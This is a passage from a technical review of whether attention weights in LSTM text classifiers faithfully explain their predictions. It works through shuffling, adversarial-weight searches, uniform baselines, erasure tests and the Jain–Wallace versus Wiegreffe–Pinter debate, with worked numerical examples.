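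Tutek and Šnajder's experiments suggest that recurrent encoders do spread evidence widely. They calculated the probability that the model would give if each hidden state in turn had all the attention. In an example from SST, most words, including ones unrelated to sentiment, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. They then trained the network with a penalty for the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. This "tying" discourages the encoder from overwriting a word with its context.

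The table gives their results for additive attention. The single-state probability is an average over hidden states, and the loss is how many points F1 drops after shuffling.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 (%) | Single-state probability | Loss | Tied: F1 (%) | Single-state probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 0.59 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 0.89 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 0.62 | 14.6 |
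| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 0.81 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 0.58 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 0.63 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 0.53 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 0.57 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 0.53 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, but on four of the five datasets it at least tripled the damage from shuffling. The neutral words in a tied network stay near the decision boundary, so a shuffle that moves attention weight to them leaves the classifier with less evidence.

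Adding layers to the ordinary LSTM had the opposite effect. With one, two and three layers, shuffling lowered F1 on IMDB by 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points, while F1 before shuffling stayed at about 88. Tutek and Šnajder call these preliminary results far from conclusive, but they are what one would expect if each layer mixes the words further. On 20 Newsgroups, the three-layer network's F1 did not drop with either shuffled or uniform weights. That could mean identical raw scores or flat attention, and F1 alone can't distinguish the two. Serrano and Smith's erasure tests also suggest that recurrent encoders spread information across words, since more attention weights had to be erased to change the decisions of networks with these encoders than of networks whose encoders look only at close neighbours or that have no encoder.

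To tell repetition from spreading, the tester has to run the encoder again on parts of the text. Suppose a review reads "The food was superb. We sat by the window," and the hidden states of both sentences have raw scores near 3 when the network reads the whole review. If the second sentence's scores stay near 3 when the network reads it alone, the network treats its words as positive. If the scores drop to near zero, the encoder must have carried the evidence over from the first sentence. In a longer text, the evidence is repeated if many sentences lead to the same class when run separately, and spread if only one does but the raw scores are similar throughout the full text.

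Some networks favour one class when they read a short, neutral text, which could make repetition look more common than it is, so the tester should run some plainly neutral sentences for comparison. A useful second check is to delete the most informative sentence and run the encoder on the rest. The prediction should stay the same if other sentences repeat the evidence, but change if the encoder had only spread it from the deleted sentence.

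### Tasks that don't need attention

If a plain average of the hidden states can solve a task, training may not make the predictions depend much on which hidden states get the most weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a plain average is enough using the uniform baseline, the same LSTM trained with equal attention weights.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights | Difference |
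|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They concluded that the two news datasets were not useful for deciding whether attention explains predictions, and dropped them from later experiments. They kept SST as a borderline case. The difference on 20 Newsgroups is too small to rely on, because the test set has only 334 texts and a gap of 0.008 amounts to about three of them.

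The diabetes result is more surprising. A plain average gives a drug's name in a typical summary a weight of only 1/1,858, yet the network still reached an F1 of 0.706. The encoder probably made up for the missing attention by spreading information about the drug to the representations of other words. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network that encodes each word separately, again with uniform weights, it scored only 0.404 on diabetes. On SST, replacing the LSTM in the same way lowered the score only from 0.822 to 0.812.

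When a uniform baseline does well, it is plausible but not guaranteed that shuffling will have little effect. On 20 Newsgroups, Wiegreffe and Pinter lost less than one point of F1 by training without learned attention. Tutek and Šnajder used the same data and almost the same architecture, but their trained networks lost 14.1 points with additive attention and 36.8 with dot-product attention when the weights were shuffled. Vashishth and colleagues found the same pattern within a single set of experiments. Training their standard network with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDB and 0.5 on Yelp, while shuffling lowered it by 5.1 and 7.8 points.

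These results are compatible because a network can solve the task in more than one way. A network trained with uniform weights learns hidden states that work well in a plain average. A network trained with attention can have unhelpful raw scores at positions that get little weight, and a shuffle gives those scores more weight. So the uniform baseline alone can't explain why a particular trained network is stable. The tester also needs to look at that network's raw scores. If they are similar and the baseline does well, the tester can reasonably conclude that differences between the scores would have helped little in training.

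### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need only stored numbers and to leave retraining until last.

1. Make sure the shuffled weights reach the output. Some programs recompute the attention weights on every run and silently discard the replacements. Putting all the weight on one position, then on another, should change the log-odds at least in the later decimals. If they are identical for every position, the code is probably at fault.
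2. Check whether the weights are flat. The quantity √(Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)²) is 0 for uniform weights and almost 1 when one word has all the weight.
3. Compare the changes in log-odds with the changes in probability. If the log-odds move a lot, saturation is hiding the effect, and there is no stability in the raw score to explain.
4. If the log-odds barely move, compute the raw scores and their standard deviation. Look at the highest and lowest values too, because the median output change can miss a few extreme positions.
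5. If the raw scores are similar, compute the conicity and run the sentences separately. Low conicity with similar raw scores means that the hidden states differ, but not in the direction the output layer uses. The separate sentences show whether the text repeats its evidence or the encoder spreads it.
6. Train the uniform baseline, preferably from several random starting points, since differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

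More than one cause can apply to the same text, so the tester may need to keep checking after finding one. The variance formula gives the standard deviation of the shuffled log-odds as the quantity in step 2 times the standard deviation of the raw scores (computed with divisor T − 1), so the tester can judge how much each contributes.

Suppose a review has a predicted probability of 0.98, a largest weight of 0.6 and a median output change of 0.004. The quantity in step 2 is also about 0.6, so the weights are far from uniform. The log-odds typically move by about 0.2. Saturation reduces the effect of that move on the probability, but even at a probability of 0.5 the same move would change the prediction by only 0.05. The standard deviation of the raw scores must be roughly 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, which is small compared with log-odds of 3.9. Similar raw scores are therefore the main reason the prediction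 barely changes. If the tester then runs the review's eight sentences separately and only one is classified as positive, the encoder has spread the evidence from that sentence to the rest of the review.

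## Whether an unchanged prediction discredits the weights

If attention to quite different words would have produced the same prediction, Jain and Wallace conclude, the original heat map can't be the reason for it. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. To explain a prediction by a heat map is to claim that the model made it because most of the attention went to the highlighted words.
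2. If that claim is true, the prediction would have been different with the attention on quite different words.
3. For many texts, it would have been the same.
4. So for those texts, the heat map does not explain the prediction.

The argument doesn't require knowing the real reason for a prediction. It is also compatible with attention improving performance, which Jain and Wallace accept. Shuffling and searching for alternative weights both support the third premise, but most of the dispute is about the second.

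Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have more than one plausible explanation. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but they grant that someone might be content with a heat map that shows only one sufficient reason. They also grant that the attention layer may assign the alternative weights a low likelihood, in which case the model might never produce them.

The second premise is a counterfactual, and Naim and Asher (2024) point out in *On explaining with attention matrices* that judging a counterfactual requires a measure of which alternatives are most similar to the actual case. Someone who asks whether a house would have burned down without the cigarette imagines the same house without the cigarette and doesn't add a lightning strike. For a heat map that highlights "waste", the closest alternative removes the weight on "waste" and keeps the proportions among the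 other words, as an erasure test does. A shuffle changes the weights much more, and a search for the most distant weights changes them as much as it can. An unchanged prediction under such weights is therefore only indirect evidence that "waste" made no difference.

### Searching for adversarial attention

Shuffling can only rearrange the weights a text already has. Jain and Wallace also searched among all possible weights for adversarial attention, which differs as much as possible from the original while the prediction stays nearly the same. For each text, they kept the hidden states fixed and looked for k sets of weights, α^(1) to α^(k), that maximise

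Σ_i JSD(α^(i), α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α^(i), α^(j))

subject to TVD(ŷ^(i), ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights α. The second rewards distance between the new sets, so that the search doesn't return the same answer k times. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, a gradient-based optimiser replaces the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it. (The published formula adds this penalty to the quantity being maximised, which would reward violations. It should be subtracted.)

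JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence mentioned earlier:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ_t α_t log(α_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t β_t log(β_t / m_t), where m_t = (α_t + β_t)/2

The JSD is 0 for identical weights. If no word has weight in both sets, m_t is half of whichever weight is positive, so every logarithm equals log 2 and the JSD reaches its maximum for texts of any length, log 2, or about 0.69. In this report's first table, the shuffled weights for the nine-word review have a JSD of 0.38 from the original weights.

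For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum possible. This was only slightly harder when the largest original weight was high. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, with low divergences.

The raw scores help to explain both results. With a linear output layer, the search needs only two positions, u and w, whose raw scores r_u and r_w lie on either side of the original log-odds L. Giving w the weight (L − r_u)/(r_w − r_u) and u the remaining weight reproduces L exactly. A long text will often contain such a pair among the words that originally had little attention. The search fails when the heavily weighted words have the most extreme raw scores and no other word's score comes close, as is probably true of a drug name that reveals diabetes.

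In the earlier four-word example, both models gave the words weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In the model with similar raw scores, a search can move all the weight to the third word within the tolerance of 0.01, which gives a JSD of 0.53. In the model with mixed scores, the first word must keep a weight of at least 0.59, and the JSD can't exceed about 0.12.

The tolerance is also much looser in log-odds for confident predictions. For the film review with an output of 0.01, any weights that give an output below 0.02 pass, so the log-odds can take any value below about −3.9. For a prediction of 0.5, the log-odds can move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the search's successes may therefore be due to saturation, and setting the tolerance on the log-odds would avoid this.

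A search can find alternative weights that random shuffles rarely hit, such as those on the other "garden" in the bAbI passage, which changed the output by only 0.003. If a thorough search finds no weights far from the original that leave the output nearly unchanged, that is evidence that none exist, which 100 shuffles can't establish. But the optimiser may miss the best solution, so the divergence it reports is a lower bound on the largest possible.

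But a search can't show how common the alternatives are. It may find one for a text where 99 shuffles in 100 would change the decision. Shuffling estimates that frequency, and it keeps the weights as concentrated as they were, which a search may not do. Shuffling is therefore the better test of whether attention usually matters, while a search is better for testing whether a heat map is unique.

Jain and Wallace suggest reporting the largest divergence found as a measure of how reliable a heat map is. A heat map with a maximum divergence of 0.12 deserves more trust than one with 0.6, so this measure would fit Jacovi and Goldberg's call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

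### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that the existence of other weights doesn't discredit the original ones, because attention is supposed to provide an explanation, not the only one. Since a two-class network reduces a text to one number, they expect many weightings to produce the same prediction, especially if the tester can choose new weights for each text separately.

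A review of 179 words has 179 weights. One equation makes them add up to 1 and another fixes the log-odds, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. Naim and Asher prove a related result for the weighted average of the hidden states: if a text has at least two more positions than the hidden states have dimensions, different weights can give exactly the same average. The hidden states in Jain and Wallace's classifiers have at most 256 dimensions, and the diabetes summaries average 1,858 words. For a typical summary, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same context vector, and so the same prediction, whatever the output layer.

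This makes the search's success unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the heat map causes the output. If two heat maps lead to the same output, the difference between them can't be the reason for it, whether the outputs match because of arithmetic or because of some oddity of the network.

The reply is stronger when each alternative is itself a reason for the prediction. Naim and Asher give the example of a film review with several favourable passages, where a high weight on any one of them would be enough for a positive classification. A heat map that highlights one passage is then incomplete but not false. "Waste" and "was" are harder to defend this way. "Was" is not negative, so its hidden state can support a negative prediction only by carrying information from other words or through some quirk of training. The weights may well identify one of several sufficient sets of hidden states,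 but a heat map printed over words suggests that the highlighted words themselves support the prediction.

Naim and Asher try to restore uniqueness by removing the part of the weights that does not affect the attention layer's output. All sets of weights that produce the same output then reduce to a single set, which they call efficient attention. When they applied this to original and adversarial weights with the same predictions, the reduced weights agreed within numerical precision.

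They also claim to prove that the reduced weights are never negative, but this isn't always true. Suppose three positions have raw scores of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The method changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still add up to 1 and give the same log-odds, but a heat map can't show −0.15 as a share of attention.

### Variation between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace did not indicate how much attention weights vary anyway. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this in the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, using eight random starting points.

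On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable, so the large divergences that a search finds there can't be dismissed as ordinary variation. On negative diabetes cases, the weights varied a lot anyway, so it is less impressive that an adversary can change them.

Seed variation gives a useful scale for the JSD, but it doesn't test faithfulness. Two training runs produce two networks with different hidden states, and each heat map could be accurate for its own network. The variation matters more to someone who wants to learn about the patient, because if equally accurate networks highlight different words in the same discharge summary, the highlighted words are partly an accident of training.

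### An adversary trained as a whole model

Jain and Wallace's search invents new weights for each text, and no attention layer has to be able to compute them. (Whether such weights are a fair test of a trained model is a separate objection.) Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its loss on each text is

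TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b is the original and KL(α_a ‖ α_b) = Σ_t α_at log(α_at / α_bt). The larger λ is, the more the adversary gains by moving its attention away from the original's. Because one set of parameters must produce the weights for every text, the adversary has much less freedom than a text-by-text search.

The table gives test results for three kinds of adversary. With λ = 0, the network only imitates predictions. The moderate adversary is the one with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The last three columns are for λ = 0.001.

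| Dataset | Original F1 | TVD at λ = 0 | Moderate: JSD | TVD | F1 | λ = 0.001: JSD | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.032 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 0.815 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.011 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |

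Moderately different heat maps barely change a model's predictions. On SST, even a network with no incentive to change its attention differed from the original's predictions by 0.032 on average, and raising the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to 0.623 increased that difference by only 0.006. On diabetes, however, raising the JSD to 0.646 lowered F1 by more than 8 points.

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they argue that the text-by-text search considerably exaggerates how easy it is, because it reaches large divergences with much smaller changes in prediction than the trained adversary does. For "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary had to leave several words with weights above 0.1.

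The trained adversary is more realistic than a search because it produces its own weights, but it also has its own hidden states. It shows that another network could make nearly the same predictions with a different heat map. This would show that the original heat map is unfaithful only if two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption. It is hard to believe in general, since two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different symptoms.

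An adversary of this kind can still do harm. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes experiments by Pruthi and colleagues on gender-biased data. A training penalty kept attention away from pronouns and other gendered words, but the models still used those words to make predictions. People who looked at the heat maps wrongly believed the models were unbiased. Anyone who inspects a heat map supplied by a model's developer should therefore ask how the developer trained the attention layer.

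### Guiding a word-by-word classifier

To test whether learned attention weights contain useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model. They replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. During both training and testing, the model averaged that layer's outputs using fixed weights supplied from outside for each text. In one variant, the simpler model learned its own weights instead.

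The table gives the F1 scores. The adversarial weights come from the networks trained with λ = 0.001.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

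The simple classifier scored higher with the original LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself on all four datasets, although the margins on SST are small. On IMDB, the classifier with the LSTM's weights matched the LSTM's own F1 of 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and encode a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

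The adversarial weights did worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDB. This makes sense because training rewarded the adversary for avoiding the words that the original LSTM favoured, which are often the informative ones. The result is clearest on IMDB, where the adversarial LSTM itself had an F1 of 0.905, so its encoder must have put useful information at positions whose own words were not very informative. On diabetes, the adversarial weights may have failed partly because the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.

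Anaemia doesn't fit the pattern, because the adversarial weights were as good as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the adversarial weights' smaller divergence from the originals, about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That gap seems too small to explain much. They also mention the large share of positive cases and the few telltale words in them, which may be the better explanation.

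The experiment shows that the weights contain information about the right answer, but weights can do this without being faithful. Suppose an LSTM gave most of its attention to "the" in every positive review and to "and" in every negative one. A word-by-word classifier guided by these weights would learn to treat "the" as positive and "and" as negative, and would score almost perfectly. Yet the weights would not show which words had led the LSTM to its decisions.

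The experiment also doesn't establish that the original LSTM used the information in its weights. If its hidden states all had similar raw scores, its predictions would barely depend on how the weights were distributed, even if another classifier found them useful. A measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model can't by itself show what a particular model did. The guided classifier does give good reason to reject the stronger claim that attention weights are meaningless, and it suggests that the adversarial heat maps are worse guides to informative words than the originals.

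### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter find the evidence that attention correlates poorly with gradients convincing. The two sides disagree about how much the weights can change if one network has to produce them for every text. Results from the trained adversaries suggest that the weights can change quite a lot on sentiment data with little effect on the predictions, but less on diabetes data.

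The rest of the dispute depends on what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace want to know which words are responsible for an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation, even if it is inaccurate. By that definition, a second explanation does not discredit the first. Only people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, and Jain and Wallace did not ask anyone to do so.

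Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to make clear how the model gets from its inputs to its output. They write that analysing attention doesn't reveal this if a model can produce diverse weights for the same prediction. They conclude by warning researchers against expecting "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Their reply about exclusivity is therefore a much weaker defence of attention's faithfulness than the phrase "not not explanation" implies.

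### Later assessments

Bibal and colleagues also identify exclusivity as the main disagreement between the two papers. They report an objection by Grimsley and colleagues that goes further than either paper, which is that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This seems too strong for a single attention layer. A shuffle holds the hidden states and the output layer fixed, so it isolates the effect of reassigning the weights, even if that effect would differ in another network.

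Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the conflicting tests in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concludes that attention is not guaranteed to work as an explanation when the task is not specified. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more precisely, with two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. Under this definition, a heat map can be faithful for one kind of change and unfaithful for another. The adversarial search would not determine whether an ordinary LSTM's heat map is faithful, because training never exposed the output layer to the kind of weights the search finds.

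*ICE* (2026) gives a reason to keep plausibility out of the definition. It compared explanations of language models' outputs with random ones, so a win rate of 50% is no better than chance. In one set of results, attention in the small language model GPT-2 had a win rate of 44.0% on IMDB and 70.8% on AG News. On natural language inference, the researchers found no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its agreement with human judgement. People's approval is therefore no basis for choosing between two heat maps that give the same prediction.

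Researchers still infer from unchanged output that attention weights don't matter. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. The behaviour tested did not change in two models, showed preliminary signs of harm in a third, and gave mixed results that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. They conclude that these words contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive.

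That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The intervention raised the average weight on these words by only 16 to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131, which is a tiny change compared with moving a weight of 0.7 to another word. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for words five positions away, but looked for changes in behaviour at distances of 40 to 90. If the weights have hardly changed, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that they don't matter.

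## Why predictions may change a lot

Shuffling the attention weights may change a prediction a lot for several reasons. The original prediction may have depended on the words with high weights. But the output layer may also be failing on weights that never occurred in training, or the network may be using the weights themselves to encode the answer. In tasks with two input texts, shuffling may keep information about the question from reaching the classifier. Even if the prediction did depend on the highly weighted words, the word with the highest weight need not be the most important one.

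### Weights the output layer never met in training

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the attention layer, which computes the attention weights, is trained together with the encoder and the output layer, so "the way they work depends on each other". Replacing the weights by hand therefore degrades the model.

They direct this objection at Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, which left the predictions almost unchanged. It seems stronger against large changes, because damage to the model is an obvious possible explanation for a prediction that collapsed but a poor one for a prediction that barely moved.

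Statisticians have the same problem when they measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values across a dataset. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In a simulation with ten variables, two of them strongly correlated, shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than three other variables with the same true effect. The random forests and neural networks extrapolated badly because they had been trained on almost no cases where one of the pair was high and the other low. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) calls such cases "impossible data" and proposes restricted shuffles that avoid them.

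Linear models did not have this problem in the simulation. That matters here because the output layer in Jain and Wallace's networks is linear before the final squashing. It can't behave erratically on an unfamiliar average, since the log-odds are always the weighted average of the raw scores. The raw scores themselves are the weak point. For a text with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score at position t is

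∂loss/∂r_t = α_t (ŷ − y)

Training therefore corrects each raw score in proportion to its attention weight. In the nine-word film review, "brilliant" has a weight of 0.555 and "by" a weight of 0.028, so the correction is about 20 times as strong at "brilliant". The raw score at "by" still changes during training, because the network uses the same parameters at every position, but training does little to make that score sensible. A shuffle can give that score more than half of the total weight.

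Researchers who alter other internal states of networks face the same difficulty. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push these states outside their natural range. They call the divergence harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. With a linear output layer, a change in the context vector is harmless if at right angles to θ. With more nonlinear layers, it is much harder to tell harmless changes from pernicious ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

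In question answering, a tester can avoid unfamiliar weights by using those the network computes for another question about the same passage. If the classifier receives only the context vector, that vector is one it would also get in ordinary use, so a mismatch can't explain a changed answer. Single-sequence tasks have no second question to take weights from, but the tester can still measure how far the shuffled context vectors are from those of the training texts.

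### The cost of losing attention and the cost of a mismatch

Vashishth and colleagues' experiments with uniform weights help to separate the two effects. Some networks were trained with uniform weights and so had a chance to adapt to them, while others were given them only after ordinary training. The difference between the two groups' drops in performance is a rough measure of the mismatch.

The table gives their results for networks with the standard attention layer. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Multi30k, which is scored in BLEU.

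| Dataset | Original score | Loss, uniform in training and use | Loss, uniform in use only | Difference | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 1.1 | 41.0 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 | 25.1 | 54.8 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | 10.4 | 29.4 | 19.0 | 29.7 |

Training the network with uniform attention weights, instead of imposing them afterward, removes almost nine tenths of the performance loss on IMDB, about 45% on the CNN questions and about 65% on Multi30k. Freshly drawn random weights gave nearly the same results. On IMDB, the loss was 0.6 when the network trained with them and 6.4 when they were imposed afterward. The corresponding losses were 30.9 and 55.9 on CNN, and 10.1 and 29.4 on Multi30k.

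The translation results are a good reason not to treat the damage from shuffling as a measure of how much a task needs attention. On Multi30k, shuffling reduces the BLEU score almost to zero, but a network trained with uniform weights scored 20.9, two thirds of the original score. Similarly, on CNN, a network trained with uniform weights answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, presumably by favouring names that are prominent in the article, while the one that lost its learned weights only after training answered 7.5% correctly.

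SNLI shows almost no mismatch because both networks already perform at chance once they lose access to the hypothesis, so their accuracy can't fall much further.

The table has no matching pair of figures for shuffling because Vashishth and colleagues did not train any networks with shuffled weights. Such a network might not be very informative anyway. If a random word receives the largest weight at every training step, concentrating the weights does not help the network predict, so the attention layer would probably learn to spread them evenly, making the result close to the uniform baseline.

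### What retraining leaves unsettled

A network trained with uniform weights may solve the task differently, so its performance doesn't show how the original network worked. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes the general point that if an altered input had been part of the training distribution, "we would be talking about a different model".

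Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining as one alternative to shuffling, but they note that a model retrained without one variable relies more on a correlated one. The missing variable then looks less important than it was to the original model. Hidden states in a recurrent network can replace each other in the same way, because the encoder can learn to copy the evidence to more positions.

For this reason, the difference in the table can overstate the mismatch. Suppose a ten-word review contains the word "superb", with a weight of 0.91 and a raw score of 6. The other nine words each have a weight of 0.01 and a raw score of −0.8. The network gives a probability of 0.995 that the review is positive. Uniform weights reduce the log-odds to −0.12 and the probability to 0.47, so the network gets the review wrong. A network trained with uniform weights might learn to give the other nine words raw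 scores of 0, which would raise the probability to 0.65. The comparison would then count the whole error as part of the mismatch, even though the original network relied on "superb".

A compromise is to freeze the encoder and the attention layer, shuffle the attention weights, and retrain only the output layer. If accuracy largely recovers, many hidden states contained the evidence, but the old output layer couldn't use it. If accuracy doesn't recover, the evidence was probably concentrated in the hidden states that had high attention weights before shuffling. Retraining the output layer still changes the model, but the frozen encoder can't move evidence between hidden states.

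### Weights that carry the label

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that use the pattern of attention weights as a message. In its extreme example, the attention layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The later layers can then predict the class by which end of the text is highlighted, whatever the words are. The paper calls this a combinatorial shortcut.

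Researchers showed that this happens in practice by training classifiers on IMDB reviews and adding the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The attention layer used the whole review to compute its weights, but it could place them only on the first five words and the four letters. The letters contain no information about the film, so the attention layer should have ignored them.

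Instead, the network with the simplest later layers put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" together in negative reviews. These figures are averages over ten training runs. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network favored the same letters across runs because the fixed word vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

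They did not shuffle the weights, but it is fairly clear that a shuffle would often move the large weight from "A" to another letter or an arbitrary word, and that many positive predictions would probably turn negative. The median output change could be large even though the heat map highlights a meaningless letter. The heat map is accurate in that the later layers use the vector at "A", but it doesn't show which words of the review made it positive.

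A tester can check whether the attention weights encode the label by comparing, across classes, how much attention goes to tokens that occur in nearly every text, such as "the", full stops and end markers. If "the" gets 40% of the attention in positive reviews and 2% in negative ones, the weights probably encode the label.

As a remedy, Bai and colleagues propose training the later layers with random attention weights, freezing them, and only then training the attention layer. The later layers can't learn a code from random weights. This should also reduce the mismatch in a shuffling test, provided the random weights are about as concentrated as those the attention layer will eventually produce. On a long text, random weights like those Vashishth and colleagues used are nearly uniform, so they would not prepare the output layer for a single large weight.

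### Why a large change does not confirm the ranking

In a heat map of attention weights, words with more weight appear to matter more. Shuffling is a poor test of that ranking because almost every shuffle moves all the large weights at once. If the prediction changes, this mostly shows that the large weights can't be moved to arbitrary words without affecting it, and doesn't show that the word with the most weight matters more than the word with the second most.

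In this invented example, a 20-word review has two words with large weights, and the network gives it a 0.943 probability of being positive.

| Word | Weight | Raw score | Contribution to log-odds | Probability after erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.995 |
| superb | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.429 |
| each of the other 18 | 0.011 | −2 | −0.022 | 0.946 |

About 80% of shuffles move both large weights to the other 18 words, which reduces the probability to 0.137. The median output change is therefore 0.806. Yet "film", the word with the highest weight, contributes almost nothing, and erasing it makes the network more confident. (Transformers have an extreme form of this in attention sinks, positions that draw much of the weight but add little to the output.)

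Swapping just two weights is a more direct test of the ranking. If the tester swaps the weights of positions i and j, the log-odds change by

(α_i − α_j)(r_j − r_i)

When the prediction is positive and word i has a larger weight than word j, swapping their weights should lower the log-odds if the network treats i as stronger evidence. Swapping the weights of "film" and "superb" raises the log-odds by 1.92, so the heat map ranks these two words in the wrong order.

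Serrano and Smith tested the ranking with erasure, using networks that sorted reviews into five or ten ratings and questions into ten topics. They focused on hierarchical networks, whose last attention layer weights whole sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged "in the vast majority of cases". They found this surprising because these networks typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

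The algebra of erasure makes it less surprising. After the tester erases position t and rescales the other weights, the log-odds are

(L − α_t r_t) / (1 − α_t)

A positive decision therefore changes only if α_t r_t is greater than L, which means that the remaining positions together would give a negative decision. Shuffling is much more drastic, and it lowered the accuracy of Vashishth and colleagues' hierarchical network on Yelp by 10.7 points. Serrano and Smith also used Yelp reviews and networks of this kind, so the same sort of classifier can be sensitive to shuffling and still keep most of its decisions when it loses its top sentence.

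Attention weights were somewhat useful for ranking items by their effect on the prediction. The item with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than a randomly chosen one, and most exceptions involved two items with similar weights. But even when the highest weight was 0.4 above the random item's weight, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

Serrano and Smith counted how many items they had to erase, one after another, before the model's decision changed. They compared erasing in the order given by attention with erasing in the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it beat the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about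 as well as the gradient order or better.

With two classes and a linear output layer, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to α_t is r_t. The gradient order therefore uses r_t, which a heat map doesn't show. In the example above, the gradient order starts with "superb" and changes the decision after one erasure, while the attention order starts with "film" and takes two.

Erasure can also create a mismatch with training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to keep the average from shrinking towards zero, which the network had never seen in training. But once the erased items account for 95% of the original weight, rescaling multiplies every remaining weight by 20, and the output layer again depends on hidden states that received little weight in training. The first few erasures are therefore better evidence than the later ones.

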